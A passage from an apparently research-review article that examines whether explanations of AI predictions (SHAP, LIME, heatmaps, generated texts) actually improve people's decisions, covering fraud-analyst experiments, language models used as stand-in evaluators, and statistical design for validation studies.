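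The recent evidence on sparsity in counterfactual explanations comes from preferences and ratings. In a pilot study for *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025), 63% of people preferred counterfactuals with the smallest total change, and 69% preferred those with the fewest changed features, over alternatives that accounted for how much each feature mattered. These majorities are small for properties that researchers routinely optimise. In *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities*, Domnich, Veski and colleagues (2025) had 206 people rate counterfactuals and found that complexity ratings were largely independent of satisfaction. Neither result shows whether shorter counterfactuals help people do anything better.

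Ratings of detail can also change when the explanation does not. In *Explanation Navigator* (2026), people rated a feature-importance explanation as less detailed when the interface showed what the explanation did and didn't cover. Ratings of detail rose again when the interface also offered guidance with additional information. The lower rating may well have been more accurate, since participants in the music study often misjudged what their explanations left out.

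The way an interface presents detail may matter as much as the amount. *How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?* (2026) describes an experiment in which 32 people read about the training data of a property recommender and then wrote critiques of the system. Each person got a summary or a detailed version, shown either all at once or in steps. People who got the detail in steps wrote the best critiques, with about as much mental effort as those who read summaries. Detail shown all at once was not consistently better than a summary, which fits the trouble people had with eight visible weights in the price experiments. Participants still preferred the summaries. The result needs repeating because only about eight people saw each version. A compactness score that counts words would be the same whether the text appeared in steps or all at once.

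## Whether well-scored explanations improve decisions

If a correct explanation were enough to help, people who get an AI's advice with a correct explanation should make better decisions than people who get only the advice. Studies comparing these groups use popular explanation methods or explanations designed to be as helpful as possible. They can show whether a good explanation is enough, but not whether a higher score helps more, because they don't vary correctness in steps.

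A test of whether explanations improve decisions needs a group that gets the AI's advice without explanations, because advice often helps by itself. In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2024), Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues criticise a 2018 experiment by Lundberg and colleagues for leaving this group out. In that experiment, five anaesthetists judged which patients would run low on oxygen during surgery. They did better with an AI's risk estimates and SHAP explanations than without either, but the estimates may have produced the whole gain.

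A similar problem affects tasks in which the AI is much better than people. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) looked at eight studies that had reported gains from explained advice. In all of them, the AI alone did better than people with its help. In the experiment with fake hotel reviews, for example, people got 51% right alone and 75% with help, while the AI got 87% right. An explanation can raise accuracy in such a task just by persuading people to follow the AI more often. This may be why even randomly highlighted words helped in the hotel review experiment.

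### Fraud analysts in two versions of a task

*How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) tested explanations with three professional fraud analysts who review payments to an online retailer. The retailer's model, a large collection of decision trees, gives each payment a risk score, and analysts decide the uncertain cases. In the experiment, the analysts first saw only the details of each payment, then the details and the risk score, and finally an explanation of the score as well. Each explanation listed the six features that most influenced the score, with those that raised it in red and those that lowered it in green.

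The explanations came from LIME, SHAP and TreeInterpreter, a method for models made of decision trees. The team adjusted LIME using its built-in fidelity measure, and the version of SHAP for such models calculates its values exactly, so poor calculation is unlikely to explain any lack of benefit. But the methods often disagreed about which features mattered. LIME and TreeInterpreter shared less than a quarter of their features.

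Amarasinghe and colleagues later repeated the experiment with the same analysts and methods but made it more like the analysts' real work:

- They kept the real share of fraud among these payments, 15%, whereas the earlier study had raised it to 50%.
- Analysts could pass a suspicious payment to a senior colleague instead of having to approve or decline it.
- Two placebo explanations listed either random features or irrelevant facts, such as the seconds in the payment's timestamp.
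- Analysts judged 500 payments in each condition, up from 200 or 300.
- The main measure was lost revenue instead of accuracy.

| Analysts saw | Accuracy, 2021 | Seconds, 2021 | Accuracy, 2024 | Seconds, 2024 | Lost revenue, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment details only | 62.0% | 59.5 | 76.6% | 79.2 | 9.5% |
| Details and risk score | 51.0% | 44.6 | 82.2% | 51.3 | 8.9% |
| The same, with LIME | 58.6% | 50.3 | 83.2% | 57.7 | 11.6% |
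| The same, with SHAP | 59.7% | 45.7 | 81.9% | 67.3 | 9.7% |
| The same, with TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 43.0 | 80.9% | 65.6 | 10.0% |
| The same, with random features | – | – | 82.7% | 56.3 | 9.0% |
| The same, with irrelevant facts | – | – | 81.2% | 62.2 | 9.7% |

The studies differ most on the effect of the risk score. In the 2021 study by Jesus and colleagues, the score made analysts less accurate, and explanations seemed to make up for part of the loss. In the 2024 study by Amarasinghe and colleagues, the score made analysts more accurate, and explanations added no further improvement. Amarasinghe and colleagues call their conclusion "drastically different" and describe the earlier gain from explanations as statistically significant, but Jesus and colleagues report that explanations did not significantly improve accuracy over the score alone. Neither study, then, found that adding explanations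 to the score significantly improved accuracy.

The share of fraud explains part of the remaining difference. If 15% of the payments in the 2021 study had been fraudulent and the analysts had made mistakes at the same rates, their accuracy would have been 77% with payment details only, 72% with the risk score and 78% to 80% with explanations. The finding that analysts decide best without the model's help therefore depends on the artificial share of fraud. The share of fraud doesn't explain why the score lowered accuracy in one study and raised it in the other. That may be partly chance, since the 2021 figure comes from only 200 payments.

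Accuracy is also a poor measure of success when fraud is rare, because approving every payment would be 85% accurate, better than the analysts managed in any condition. With the values that Amarasinghe and colleagues chose, the new measure is

lost revenue = (0.8 × legitimate payments declined + 3 × fraudulent payments approved) / (4 × all legitimate payments)

where each term is the total dollar value of those payments. A legitimate payment counts four times because a satisfied customer is expected to spend three times as much again later. Declining one costs 0.8 of its value, since many customers will pay another way or come back. Approving a fraudulent payment costs three times its value in refunds, lost goods, fees and further fraud. If all payments were equally large, approving everything would lose about 13% of revenue, more than in any condition. The measure also changes how the explanations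 compare. Analysts were most accurate with LIME but lost the most revenue with it, because they caught only 39% of the fraud, compared with 49% when they had the risk score alone.

None of the real explanations significantly changed lost revenue, accuracy or the share of payments that analysts passed to a senior colleague, compared with the risk score alone. Results with the placebos were similar. SHAP and TreeInterpreter slowed decisions significantly, by 16 and 14 seconds, but decision times include a 10-minute penalty for each payment passed on. Without the penalty, decisions took about 38 seconds with the risk score alone, 42 to 49 with real explanations and 49 to 53 with placebos, so analysts apparently spent about as long on meaningless explanations as on real ones.

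However, the analysts were more confident with real explanations than with placebos and thought they had better information. This is the opposite of the pattern in the pension and chess experiments described earlier, where performance differed between real explanations and placebos but ratings did not.

The evidence comes from three people who saw the conditions in a fixed order, with the placebos last. Even with 500 payments per condition, a difference of four percentage points in accuracy could go undetected. But these people do this job and were reviewing real payments, so a benefit large enough to justify the extra time would probably have shown up at least slightly in the results.

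### Accepting right and wrong advice

Bansal and colleagues wanted to know whether explanations help people catch an AI's mistakes, so they chose tasks in which people and the AI were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 people online, about 100 per condition, to judge the book and beer reviews mentioned earlier or to answer logic questions from a law-school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions.

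One group saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Other groups also saw an explanation, either highlighted words for the reviews or a short written argument for the logic questions. For beer reviews, people got 82% right alone, 89% with the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when LIME also highlighted the words that supported the AI's answer. Adding explanations brought no significant improvement over showing the answer and confidence alone in any of the three tasks.

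The averages combine two opposite effects. For beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's answer raised people's accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong. The AI was right on 42 of 50 reviews, so a gain of 2 percentage points on those would cancel out a loss of about 10 points on the other 8. For book reviews, however, explanations raised accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Most people could spot the AI's mistakes about books without help, and in 30% of the descriptions the team analysed, the participant mostly ignored the AI, compared with 11% for the logic questions. Participants may have learned to distrust the AI before its explanations could persuade them.

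Correct explanations can also cause this kind of over-reliance. In the bird experiment described earlier, they made experts more likely to accept the AI's mistakes. An explanation that accurately shows why a classifier called a review positive is also an argument for calling it positive, and a reader who sees only that argument may not look for other arguments.

To counter this, Bansal and colleagues highlighted evidence for both answers whenever the AI's confidence was low. People agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. They may have become suspicious without being able to work out the right answer themselves.

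For the reviews, a member of the team picked out the most convincing phrase for each answer as the explanation. More people said they were helped by these explanations than by LIME's (53% against 38% for beer), but their decisions were not significantly better either. This is weaker evidence about correctness than it may seem, because the phrases were chosen to convince a reader, not to show what had determined the classifier's prediction.

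### Heatmaps that give away the answer

In *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023) tested heatmaps that should have helped almost anyone. They trained one image classifier to detect trains and buses, and another on photographs in which cars, vans and trucks were wrongly labelled as trains or buses. People with some experience of machine learning then chose which classifier to use, mostly by judging which was more likely to be right about a particular photograph.

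Some participants saw "oracle" heatmaps, which the researchers drew according to simple rules. If a classifier had detected a train or bus, its heatmap highlighted a vehicle; otherwise, it highlighted something else. When both classifiers gave the same answer, the more confident one got the brighter highlight. Participants who worked out these rules from 32 examples could always tell which classifier to choose by comparing the two heatmaps.

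| Heatmaps | Right choices, shown with examples only | Right choices, shown with test questions too |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 67.8% |
| SmoothGrad | 80.0% | 48.9% |
| GradCAM | 68.6% | 66.7% |
| Oracle | 72.2% | 75.6% |

(The 67.8% comes from a single group that never saw heatmaps.)

After correction for multiple comparisons, no group differed significantly from the group without heatmaps. In a second task, participants predicted whether blurring part of a photograph would change a classifier's answer. Accuracy rose from 56.9% to 68.1% when the oracle heatmaps accompanied the test questions, but the increase was not significant either.

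With 42 people in seven groups, the study could easily have missed a useful effect. The 95% confidence interval for the 7.8-point gain in choosing a classifier runs from about −5 to 21 points. SmoothGrad had both the best and the worst results in the table, which also suggests a lot of noise. The oracle heatmap results are therefore weak evidence that perfect explanations fail, but they do show that an explanation containing the answer doesn't guarantee success, since people who had one still chose wrongly about a quarter of the time.

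The participants' own descriptions give a clearer result. In the blurring task, a classifier never changed its answer if it had not detected a train or bus. Five of the six people without heatmaps mentioned this pattern, but only three of the 24 who saw SmoothGrad or GradCAM did. The heatmaps seem to have drawn people's attention to details of single photographs and away from a simple rule that would have let them answer half of the questions.

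The oracle heatmaps also differ from explanations with a perfect correctness score, because Im and colleagues drew them to reveal the right choice, not to show which pixels the classifiers had used. A heatmap that did show those pixels would usually be less useful for choosing a classifier. So if even the oracle heatmaps don't help much, a high correctness score is unlikely to be enough for this task.

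### Where heatmaps do help

Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, reviewed 68 studies of how heatmaps for images affect what people can do. Of the 47 that included a comparison without explanations, 55% found a benefit in at least one condition, 30% found harm and 70% found no effect. (Many studies count more than once because their results varied between conditions.) The results depended mostly on the task:

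| Task | Usual effect of heatmaps |
|---|---|
| Finding out that a model relies on something it shouldn't | Benefit, the most consistent in the review |
| Learning to tell similar categories apart, with heatmaps as feedback | Benefit |
| Working out why a model confuses similar categories | None |
| Classifying images with an AI's help | Rarely a benefit, even for experts |

Heatmaps help when people need to know where to look and can recognise what they find there. For example, a heatmap can reveal a fault by showing that a classifier relies on a caption instead of the animal. But in a study where people estimated the age of faces, they presumably knew that wrinkles mattered and still couldn't translate them into an age. Similarly, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) found in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* that heatmaps taught people some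 of the features a network responded to but barely helped them predict its output for new images.

In tasks about the model, heatmaps usually helped more when the model was wrong. When people classified the image themselves, heatmaps helped only when the model was right. In a study by Sayres and colleagues, heatmaps made doctors more accurate when a disease was present but also led them to diagnose it in healthy patients. A tool with this effect could do well in a test with many sick patients and badly in screening, where most people are healthy.

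Müller also found that the quality of heatmaps had surprisingly little influence. In one study, people estimated ages equally well with normal and distorted heatmaps. In another, well-placed heatmaps made people agree with the AI whether or not it was right. However, most of these studies defined quality as highlighting what a person would consider relevant, which is closer to coherence than to correctness. The review also counts results without averaging effect sizes, and only about half of the studies reported a statistical analysis.

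### What pooled results add

Reviews that combine many experiments can detect effects that single studies miss. Müller cites a 2022 review by Schemmer and colleagues, which found that people did better with explained AI advice than without any AI, but no better than with unexplained advice. Guo and colleagues report that a 2024 meta-analysis of 370 effect sizes, mostly from older kinds of AI, also found that explanations did not significantly improve decisions.

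The same team has since published a more positive result for generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers with 1,955 effect sizes. They measured effects in standard deviations, so that accuracy, speed and other outcomes could share one scale:

| Comparison | 2024, mostly older AI | 2026, generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI against people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
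| People with AI against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

In the 2026 analysis, people gained more over working alone in experiments where the AI gave an explanation than in experiments where it did not (p = 0.002). This is the most favourable pooled result for explanations so far, but it compares different experiments, and those with explanations may also have used better models or easier tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues treat the finding as exploratory and did not correct for multiple comparisons. A gain over working alone also includes the effect of the AI's answer, as the anaesthetists' gain did. The finding is a good reason to run new experiments that give people the same generative model's answers with and without explanations. It does not show whether explanations with higher functional scores help more, because the analysis records only whether an explanation was present.

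### Why a correct explanation can leave a decision unchanged

An explanation affects a decision only if it changes what the person chooses, and the person may already have decided based on the AI's answer. In the beer task, people who saw the answer and its confidence were right 89% of the time, so an explanation could improve at most 11% of decisions. Explanations could have helped more with hotel reviews, because people could hardly tell real reviews from fake ones. Guo and colleagues estimate that the heatmaps alone would have given an ideal reasoner 40% to 50% of the improvement possible from the full text of the reviews.

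Even when there is room to improve decisions, an explanation can help only if it looks different when the AI is wrong. Often it doesn't, as with the two kinds of fox that a classifier confused. The fraud explanations were similarly weak because they listed details that analysts could already see, but not how earlier cases with those details had turned out. In interviews, the analysts asked for this context.

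Fok (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argues that explanations are useful only to the extent that they let a person verify the AI's answer. For example, a route drawn through a maze is easy to check, even if it was hard to find. Most decisions don't allow such a check with any explanation method. Guo and colleagues disagree that verification is necessary. They point out that learning how often a model is right can improve decisions without verifying any single answer, because people then know better when to rely on their own knowledge. That seems correct, but an explanation's correctness score doesn't measure whether it helps people verify an answer or decide when to rely on the model.

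Even when an explanation would reveal a mistake, checking it may take too long. Suppose an AI is wrong in one case out of ten, and spending 30 seconds on each explanation exposes half of the mistakes. A person then has to spend 10 minutes studying 20 explanations to correct one error. That is worthwhile for a cancer diagnosis but probably not for a beer review. As the AI improves, people have to read more explanations to find each mistake, so skipping them can be sensible. Among participants in Bansal and colleagues' experiments who described how they had used advice that came with explanations, only about 5% mentioned using the explanation to check the AI's reasoning. More (9%) used the highlights to read faster, which saves time but makes it easier to miss evidence that the AI has overlooked.

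## Tests that replace users with programs or language models

The fraud experiments needed professional analysts, and only three took part. Researchers can avoid this problem with a stand-in user, a program that receives an explanation and does the task a person would do with it. They then score the explanation by how well the program performs. This is still a functional score, but unlike deletion or infidelity, it depends on the task. It is useful only if the explanations that help the program also help people.

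### Programs trained to do the task

Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, train a separate program for each explanation method. The researcher first chooses a dataset, a type of model to explain, and a rule that gives the right answer to each question users would face. There are then three steps:

1. Generate examples. Each one pairs what a participant would see, such as a case and its SHAP values, with the right answer. In forward simulation, the right answer is the model's output.
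2. Train the program on some of the examples, much as participants practise with feedback.
3. Test it on new examples. Its accuracy shows how much usable information the explanations contain.

Earlier researchers had mostly written such programs by hand, using rules such as changing the feature with the largest weight. A trained program instead learns how to use an explanation.

Chen, Johnson and colleagues compared programs with people on three tasks. The first was forward simulation, for which the team used human results from a study by Hase and Bansal. They recruited 80 people for each of the other two tasks. In the second task, people judged whether raising one feature would raise the model's output. In the third, people looked for a fault in the model's training data, where the average age had replaced the real age of some high earners.

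| Task | Information shown | Program correct | People correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the output | LIME | 100% | 81.9% |
| | Anchors | 93.7% | 75.8% |
| | No explanation | 88.7% | 70.7% |
| Predict the effect of raising a feature | LIME | 99.7% | 69.4% |
| | SHAP | 64.9% | 41.4% |
| | GAM | 63.5% | 45.7% |
| | No explanation | 60.3% | 48.6% |
| Detect the fault | SHAP | 100% | 67.4% |
| | GAM | 100% | 64.4% |
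| | LIME | 75.9% | 48.0% |
| | Output only | 67.3% | 40.7% |

(Anchors states conditions that are enough for the output. A GAM is a model that adds up a separate curve for each feature. The programs had 1,000 training examples in the first two tasks and saw 1,000 cases per example in the third.)

In the second and third tasks, the explanations that worked far better for the program also worked significantly better for people. Small differences in the program's results were a poor guide to the results for people. In the second task, for example, the three weaker conditions ranked in the opposite order for people.

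The second task also shows that testing with a stand-in can reveal problems that a correctness score misses. A SHAP value can be calculated perfectly and still not answer the question, because a positive value doesn't mean that raising the feature would raise the output. LIME's weights come close to stating the answer, and the program was 93% accurate after only four examples. But this difference between the methods made the comparison easy, so the result is weaker evidence that a program could rank two moderately informative explanations.

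Trained programs are also bad at detecting when explanations harm users. People who saw SHAP values in the second task did worse than guessing (the 95% confidence interval was 35% to 48%), perhaps because they misread positive values. The program could learn from feedback to avoid that mistake. SHAP may not be the cause, though, since people who saw only outputs in the third task also did worse than guessing. *Are model explanations useful in practice?* (Chen and Talwalkar, 2023) gives a clearer example, a document-matching task in which highlights from popular methods led to significantly worse decisions, even though most participants found them helpful. A program with access to the full documents could learn to ignore the highlights.

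A high score from a trained program therefore shows only that the explanation contains the relevant information. A low score is a reasonable ground for dropping an explanation, though it can mislead if people would bring knowledge the program lacks, such as what basketball is. Chen and Talwalkar report that simulations with the online retailer's fraud data agreed with the analysts' negative results. They recommend using simulations to choose which explanations to test with people.

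### Recognising what a single unit responds to

Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced people in a narrower task and checked the replacement much more thoroughly. Each explanation in the task covers a single unit of an image network, such as one neuron, and consists of photographs that activate the unit strongly and photographs that activate it weakly. Participants see two new photographs and try to choose the one that activates the unit more. For *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), about 30 people did this for each of 767 units.

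Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, had already tried replacing such participants with measures of image similarity. Zimmermann and colleagues use DreamSim, a similarity measure trained to match human judgements. The estimated probability of choosing correctly is

p = σ(α × {[s(q⁺, E⁺) − s(q⁺, E⁻)] − [s(q⁻, E⁺) − s(q⁻, E⁻)]})

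Here q⁺ is the new photograph that activates the unit strongly and q⁻ is the one that activates it weakly. E⁺ and E⁻ are the sets of strongly and weakly activating examples, and s is the average similarity of a photograph to a set. The function σ turns the result into a probability, and α sets how quickly that probability rises. Suppose q⁺ has a similarity of 0.6 to the strong examples and 0.3 to the weak ones, while q⁻ has 0.35 and 0.4. The expression in curly brackets is (0.6 − 0.3) − (0.35 − 0.4) = 0.35, which is positive, so the program favours the right photograph. A unit's score is the average of p over 20 such pairs.

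Across networks, the average score correlated at 0.98 with people's accuracy. Across single units, the correlation was 0.80, close to the maximum of 0.82 that the researchers estimate is possible given the noise in the human data. They had set α using only 5% of the units that had human data.

They then used the score to predict how people would do on units that nobody had tested. From each of two networks, they picked the 42 units with the highest scores and the 42 with the lowest, and 236 people did the task. People did significantly better on the high-scoring units than on random ones, and significantly worse on the low-scoring ones. The correlation between score and accuracy was 0.85. Hardly any other functional score has comparable evidence that it predicts human performance. This score probably does so because people also solve the task by visual similarity. The classifier in Biessmann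 and Refiano's face experiment showed that doing the same task as people is not enough to predict how well they will do.

This success is limited to recognising which pictures activate a unit. Nobody had to predict the network's answer or make a decision with it. The main validation also compared how well people could recognise units explained in the same way, so it doesn't show which explanation method would help them more.

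An easily recognised unit may also reveal little about the network. When Zimmermann and colleagues followed a network through training, its average score was above chance before training began, peaked after one pass through the data, and then fell as the network classified photographs more accurately. They suspect that units detect simple features such as colours early in training, and that more complex features later replace these. They also hope to train networks to score well, but this could weaken the link between the score and human performance, as Goodhart's law predicts.

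### Language models as raters and participants

A language model can read the same instructions and explanations as a participant, so it needs no training for each task. *XAI-Arena* (Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.4 to rate explanations. It also had 48 people rate six explanations each, all about one telephone company customer, and found a correlation of 0.69 between the model's ratings and the participants'. The model and the participants therefore agreed fairly closely on how good the explanations seemed, but the placebo experiments showed that people's ratings can fail to distinguish informative explanations from empty ones.

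GPT-5.4 also rated how faithfully each explanation reflected the model, but it saw only the explanation and some background, without seeing the model run. For SHAP and LIME, these ratings had a correlation of −0.13 with a deletion-type score. The correlation would have been positive if the two measures agreed. Across all five methods, the method used accounted for about 87% of the variation in the ratings. The prompt named the method, so GPT-5.4 may have based its ratings on the method's reputation.

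In *Can LLM Assist in the Evaluation of the Quality of Machine Learning Explanations?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) compared people with language models on performance as well as ratings. They tested 38 people and collected 38 responses each from two older models, GPT-4o and a small Mistral model. Both people and models had to tell two species of iris apart from four measurements, with a LIME explanation, with similar flowers as examples, or with no explanation. People's accuracy differed significantly between no explanation and either kind of explanation, but not between the two kinds. Neither model reproduced this pattern. GPT-4o's accuracy didn't differ significantly between any of the three conditions, possibly because it could classify the flowers from the measurements alone. Mistral's accuracy differed even between LIME and similar flowers.

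All three groups gave higher ratings when there was an explanation. But the F statistic for understandability, which compares differences between conditions with variation within them, was 23 for people and 5,385 for GPT-4o. Thirty-eight responses from one model vary far less than responses from 38 people, so even a tiny difference between conditions can be highly statistically significant. Such a result shows that the model's ratings are consistent, but it doesn't show that users would agree with them.

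*Beyond Proxy Metrics* (Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley, 2026), the broadest comparison so far, tested 14 models on adapted versions of five human studies. It scored how well each model's ranking of the conditions matched the human ranking, with 1 being a perfect match.

| Human study | Measure | Compared | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning to estimate blood alcohol | Accuracy | 3 conditions | 0.71 |
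| Judging incomes with AI advice | Accuracy | 3 conditions | 0.67 |
| Improving a prediction model | The model's accuracy | 3 conditions | 0.57 |
| Film recommendations | Intention to watch | 6 conditions | 0.76 |
| Advice after a refused loan | Willingness to act | 200 plans | 0.51 |

Only the first three studies measured what people could do, and each compared three conditions. In these studies, the models' rankings matched the human ranking exactly in 18 of 42 cases and correlated positively with it in 39, compared with 7 and 21 expected from random rankings. These results are encouraging, but models with similar training may make similar errors, so the evidence is closer to three independent tests than to 42. The human rankings are also uncertain. In the blood-alcohol study, people scored 63.6%, 61.4% and 59.0% across the three conditions, and a repeat with new participants could easily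 change the order.

More capable models weren't reliably better stand-ins for users. GPT-5 mini agreed most closely with people overall (0.88), ahead of GPT-5.5 (0.71) and Claude 4.8 Opus (0.61). In one text task, the models were so accurate without help that explanations could improve their results only slightly.

Kenny and colleagues point out that a model can be much more accurate than people and still rank explanations correctly, as long as its advantage is similar for each one. Suppose people get 60% right with explanation A and 66% with B. A model that does 20 points better with both will rank them correctly. If it does 25 points better with A and 15 points better with B, it will score 85% and 81% and reverse the order. The ranking will be correct if the model's advantage varies by less than the difference between people's scores. Models are therefore most reliable for detecting large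 differences, which a small study with people would also detect, and least reliable for choosing between two good methods with similar results.

Collecting more responses makes a model's ranking more stable, but that ranking can still differ from the human one. Kenny and colleagues found that 100 responses recovered about 93% of a model's own pairwise rankings and 300 recovered 97%.

### Highly rated explanations read by language models

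*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) used language models instead of people to test whether highly rated explanations are useful. A forecasting model predicted a household's weekly electricity use, and GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 turned the SHAP values for each prediction into a short text. The same two language models then acted as readers and made 2,730 judgements in five experiments.

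The researchers held the quality of the texts constant by using a procedure that had scored well in *From XAI to Stories* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026). They had no low-quality texts for comparison, so the experiments can't show whether better texts help more. The quality ratings also came from language models and are a doubtful measure of correctness. Texts written without SHAP or LIME values averaged 4.24 out of 5, almost the same as texts written with them, which averaged 4.28.

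| Task | Correct without text | Correct with text |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate how wrong the forecast is | 41.7% | 39.2% |
| The same task in the placebo test | 45.0% | 47.9% |
| Predict how changed inputs would affect the forecast | 53.3% | 57.9% |
| Estimate the error after studying five examples | 36.4% | 40.5% |
| Recognise an ordinary forecast as reliable | 95.0% | 98.3% |
| Recognise a forecast from distorted inputs as unreliable | 30.0% | 15.0% |

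(In the fourth row, the text accompanied only the examples.)

In the placebo test, some readers got a text about a different week, and their accuracy was 45.8%. No difference in the first four rows or in the placebo test was significant. Average confidence rose from 3.81 out of 5 without text to 3.95 with the real text and 3.90 with the mismatched text, though the increase with the mismatched text narrowly missed significance.

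These results don't establish that the texts made no difference. Lukassen and colleagues treated anything from a 16% fall to a 20% rise in the odds of a correct answer as negligible, and they required a 95% probability that the effect lay in this range. When the first experiment compared readers who had the text and all other information with readers who had only the basic data, this probability was only 35%. In the placebo test, the plausible effects of the real text ranged from a 32% fall in the odds to more than a doubling.

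The readers' accuracy may also have been unstable. In the first two rows, readers given the text apparently had the same information, yet they got 39.2% right in one experiment and 47.9% in the other. That gap is larger than any difference between text and no text in the first four rows.

The null results also may not apply to people because the language models reading the explanations already had the SHAP values, and the text mostly put those values into words. That may add little for a model that can read a table of numbers, but the texts were meant for people who can't. Lukassen and colleagues think the gap between quality and usefulness may be larger for people, who are more easily swayed by fluent writing. It could also be smaller, because people have more to gain from seeing the numbers put into words.

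The only significant effect on accuracy was harmful. The researchers made the forecasts misleading by distorting the record of recent electricity use, making it too low in cold seasons and too high in warm ones. The texts described the resulting SHAP values as if nothing were wrong, and readers who saw the texts detected 15% of the unreliable forecasts instead of 30%. Correct photographs had a similar effect in the bird experiment.

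Readers with the text also raised fewer false alarms about ordinary forecasts (1.7% instead of 5%). The text therefore seems to have made them more likely to call any forecast reliable, rather than worse at telling good forecasts from bad ones, since d′, a standard measure of that ability, is about 1.1 with or without the text. This still harms anyone who relies on the reader to notice a failure, but a warning about unusual inputs might prevent the harm even if the explanation were no better.

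### What a stand-in has to match

None of these comparisons justifies replacing participants with language models in general. Kenny and colleagues recommend the models as a supplement to participants. *ConSim* (2025), which uses language models to test concept-based explanations, also presents them as an approximation that can motivate studies with people.

Zimmermann and colleagues' work is the best precedent for testing a replacement for users. They predicted human results before collecting them, on the same task and for units they hadn't used to tune the score, and compared the agreement with the noise in the human data. A replacement used to choose between explanations would have to predict human results in the same way for explanations that differ as little as the ones developers choose between. The tests should include groups that receive no explanation and groups that receive placebos,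 because a replacement also has to predict when explanations do nothing or cause harm.

Researchers can check an automatic evaluator before recruiting anyone. In *AutoMetrics*, Ryan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) test whether an evaluator lowers its score when someone deliberately makes a text worse, and whether the score stays nearly the same after harmless rewording. An evaluator that fails either check is not worth comparing with people. Passing both is not enough, since the researchers fitted their evaluators to human feedback and still reached rank correlations of only about 0.15 to 0.38 with human judgements on five tasks.

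Validation also applies only to the kind of user tested. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) recruited people from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to use an AI agent, and concluded that simulated users are unreliable substitutes for people in tests of such agents. A program that matches crowd workers may not match fraud analysts, who have knowledge of payments that both the crowd workers and the program lack.

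## Study designs that could settle the question

Most of the evidence so far is inconclusive because researchers compared few explanation methods, changed several things at once or tested too few people. Better designs can fix each of these problems, but the more informative ones usually need more participants.

### Correlations across many explanations

The cheapest design is to calculate a score for each of many explanations, measure how well people do with each one, and correlate the two. For an 80% chance of detecting a correlation r at the usual 5% significance level, the number of explanations needed is about

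n = 3 + (2.80 / (½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)]))²

By this calculation, a study needs 29 explanations to detect a correlation of 0.5, 85 to detect 0.3 and 194 to detect 0.2. Liedeker and colleagues had 85 counterfactuals in total, enough to detect a correlation of 0.3 across all the datasets combined but not within each one. They calculate that testing seven scores together would take about 42 explanations per dataset if the scores explain 30% of the variation in ratings, and about 89 if they explain 15%.

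These numbers assume that the human results are precise. In the earlier example of noisy judgements about photographs, two people judged each explanation, and only 40% of the variation between explanations was real. A true correlation of 0.5 would then show up as 0.32, and detecting it would take about 76 explanations instead of 29. With 12 people per explanation, 37 explanations would be enough, but they would require 444 judgements instead of 152. Collecting a few judgements on each of many explanations is therefore more efficient, as long as the analysis corrects for the noise when it estimates the correlation.

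The result also depends on what the researchers correlate. In this invented example, two methods explain the same three photographs:

| Photograph | Score, method A | People correct, method A | Score, method B | People correct, method B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 60% | 0.7 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.6 | 65% | 0.8 | 55% |
| 3 | 0.7 | 70% | 0.9 | 60% |
| Average | 0.6 | 65% | 0.8 | 55% |

Within each method, people do better with higher-scoring heatmaps. But people do worse with method B even though its average score is higher, perhaps because its heatmaps are harder to read. A developer choosing a method needs to know whether people do better with methods that have higher average scores, while the correlation within a method is more useful for deciding which of its explanations to withhold.

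A score can be good at ranking systems but poor at ranking their individual outputs, because averaging removes much of the noise in single judgements. *On conducting better validation studies of automatic metrics* (2019) reports that *BLEU*, a score for machine translation, had correlations above 0.9 with human judgements when researchers compared the averages of whole systems, but below 0.5 for single sentences.

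A high correlation across systems can still be misleading if some of the systems are obviously bad. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, looked only at pairs of systems whose scores differed as little as they usually do in practice. For these pairs, the correlation between human judgements and ROUGE, a widely used score for summaries, was close to zero. Explanation researchers should likewise report how often the higher-scoring of two methods is the better one when the scores are close.

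There is a third option, which *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?* (2026) uses for generated stories. For each input, researchers correlate the scores of the different methods with the human results, and then average over inputs:

r = (1/n) × Σ C(X_i, Y_i)

Here X_i holds the scores of all methods' explanations for input i, Y_i holds the human results, and C is the correlation between them. Computing the correlation separately for each input removes a problem in the study by Kares and colleagues, where easy images may have produced both better scores and better human performance. In the table, this correlation is −1 for every photograph, although the correlation across photographs is +1 within each method.

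A good study would calculate all three. For example, ten methods applied to 85 photographs would produce 850 explanations. If each explanation were judged twice and each person made 30 judgements, the study would need only 57 people. No one should see the same photograph twice. Ten methods are still few for comparing averages, because a correlation across them would have to exceed about 0.63 to be significant. A correlation also can't show whether the property the score measures is what helped people.

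### Graded experiments

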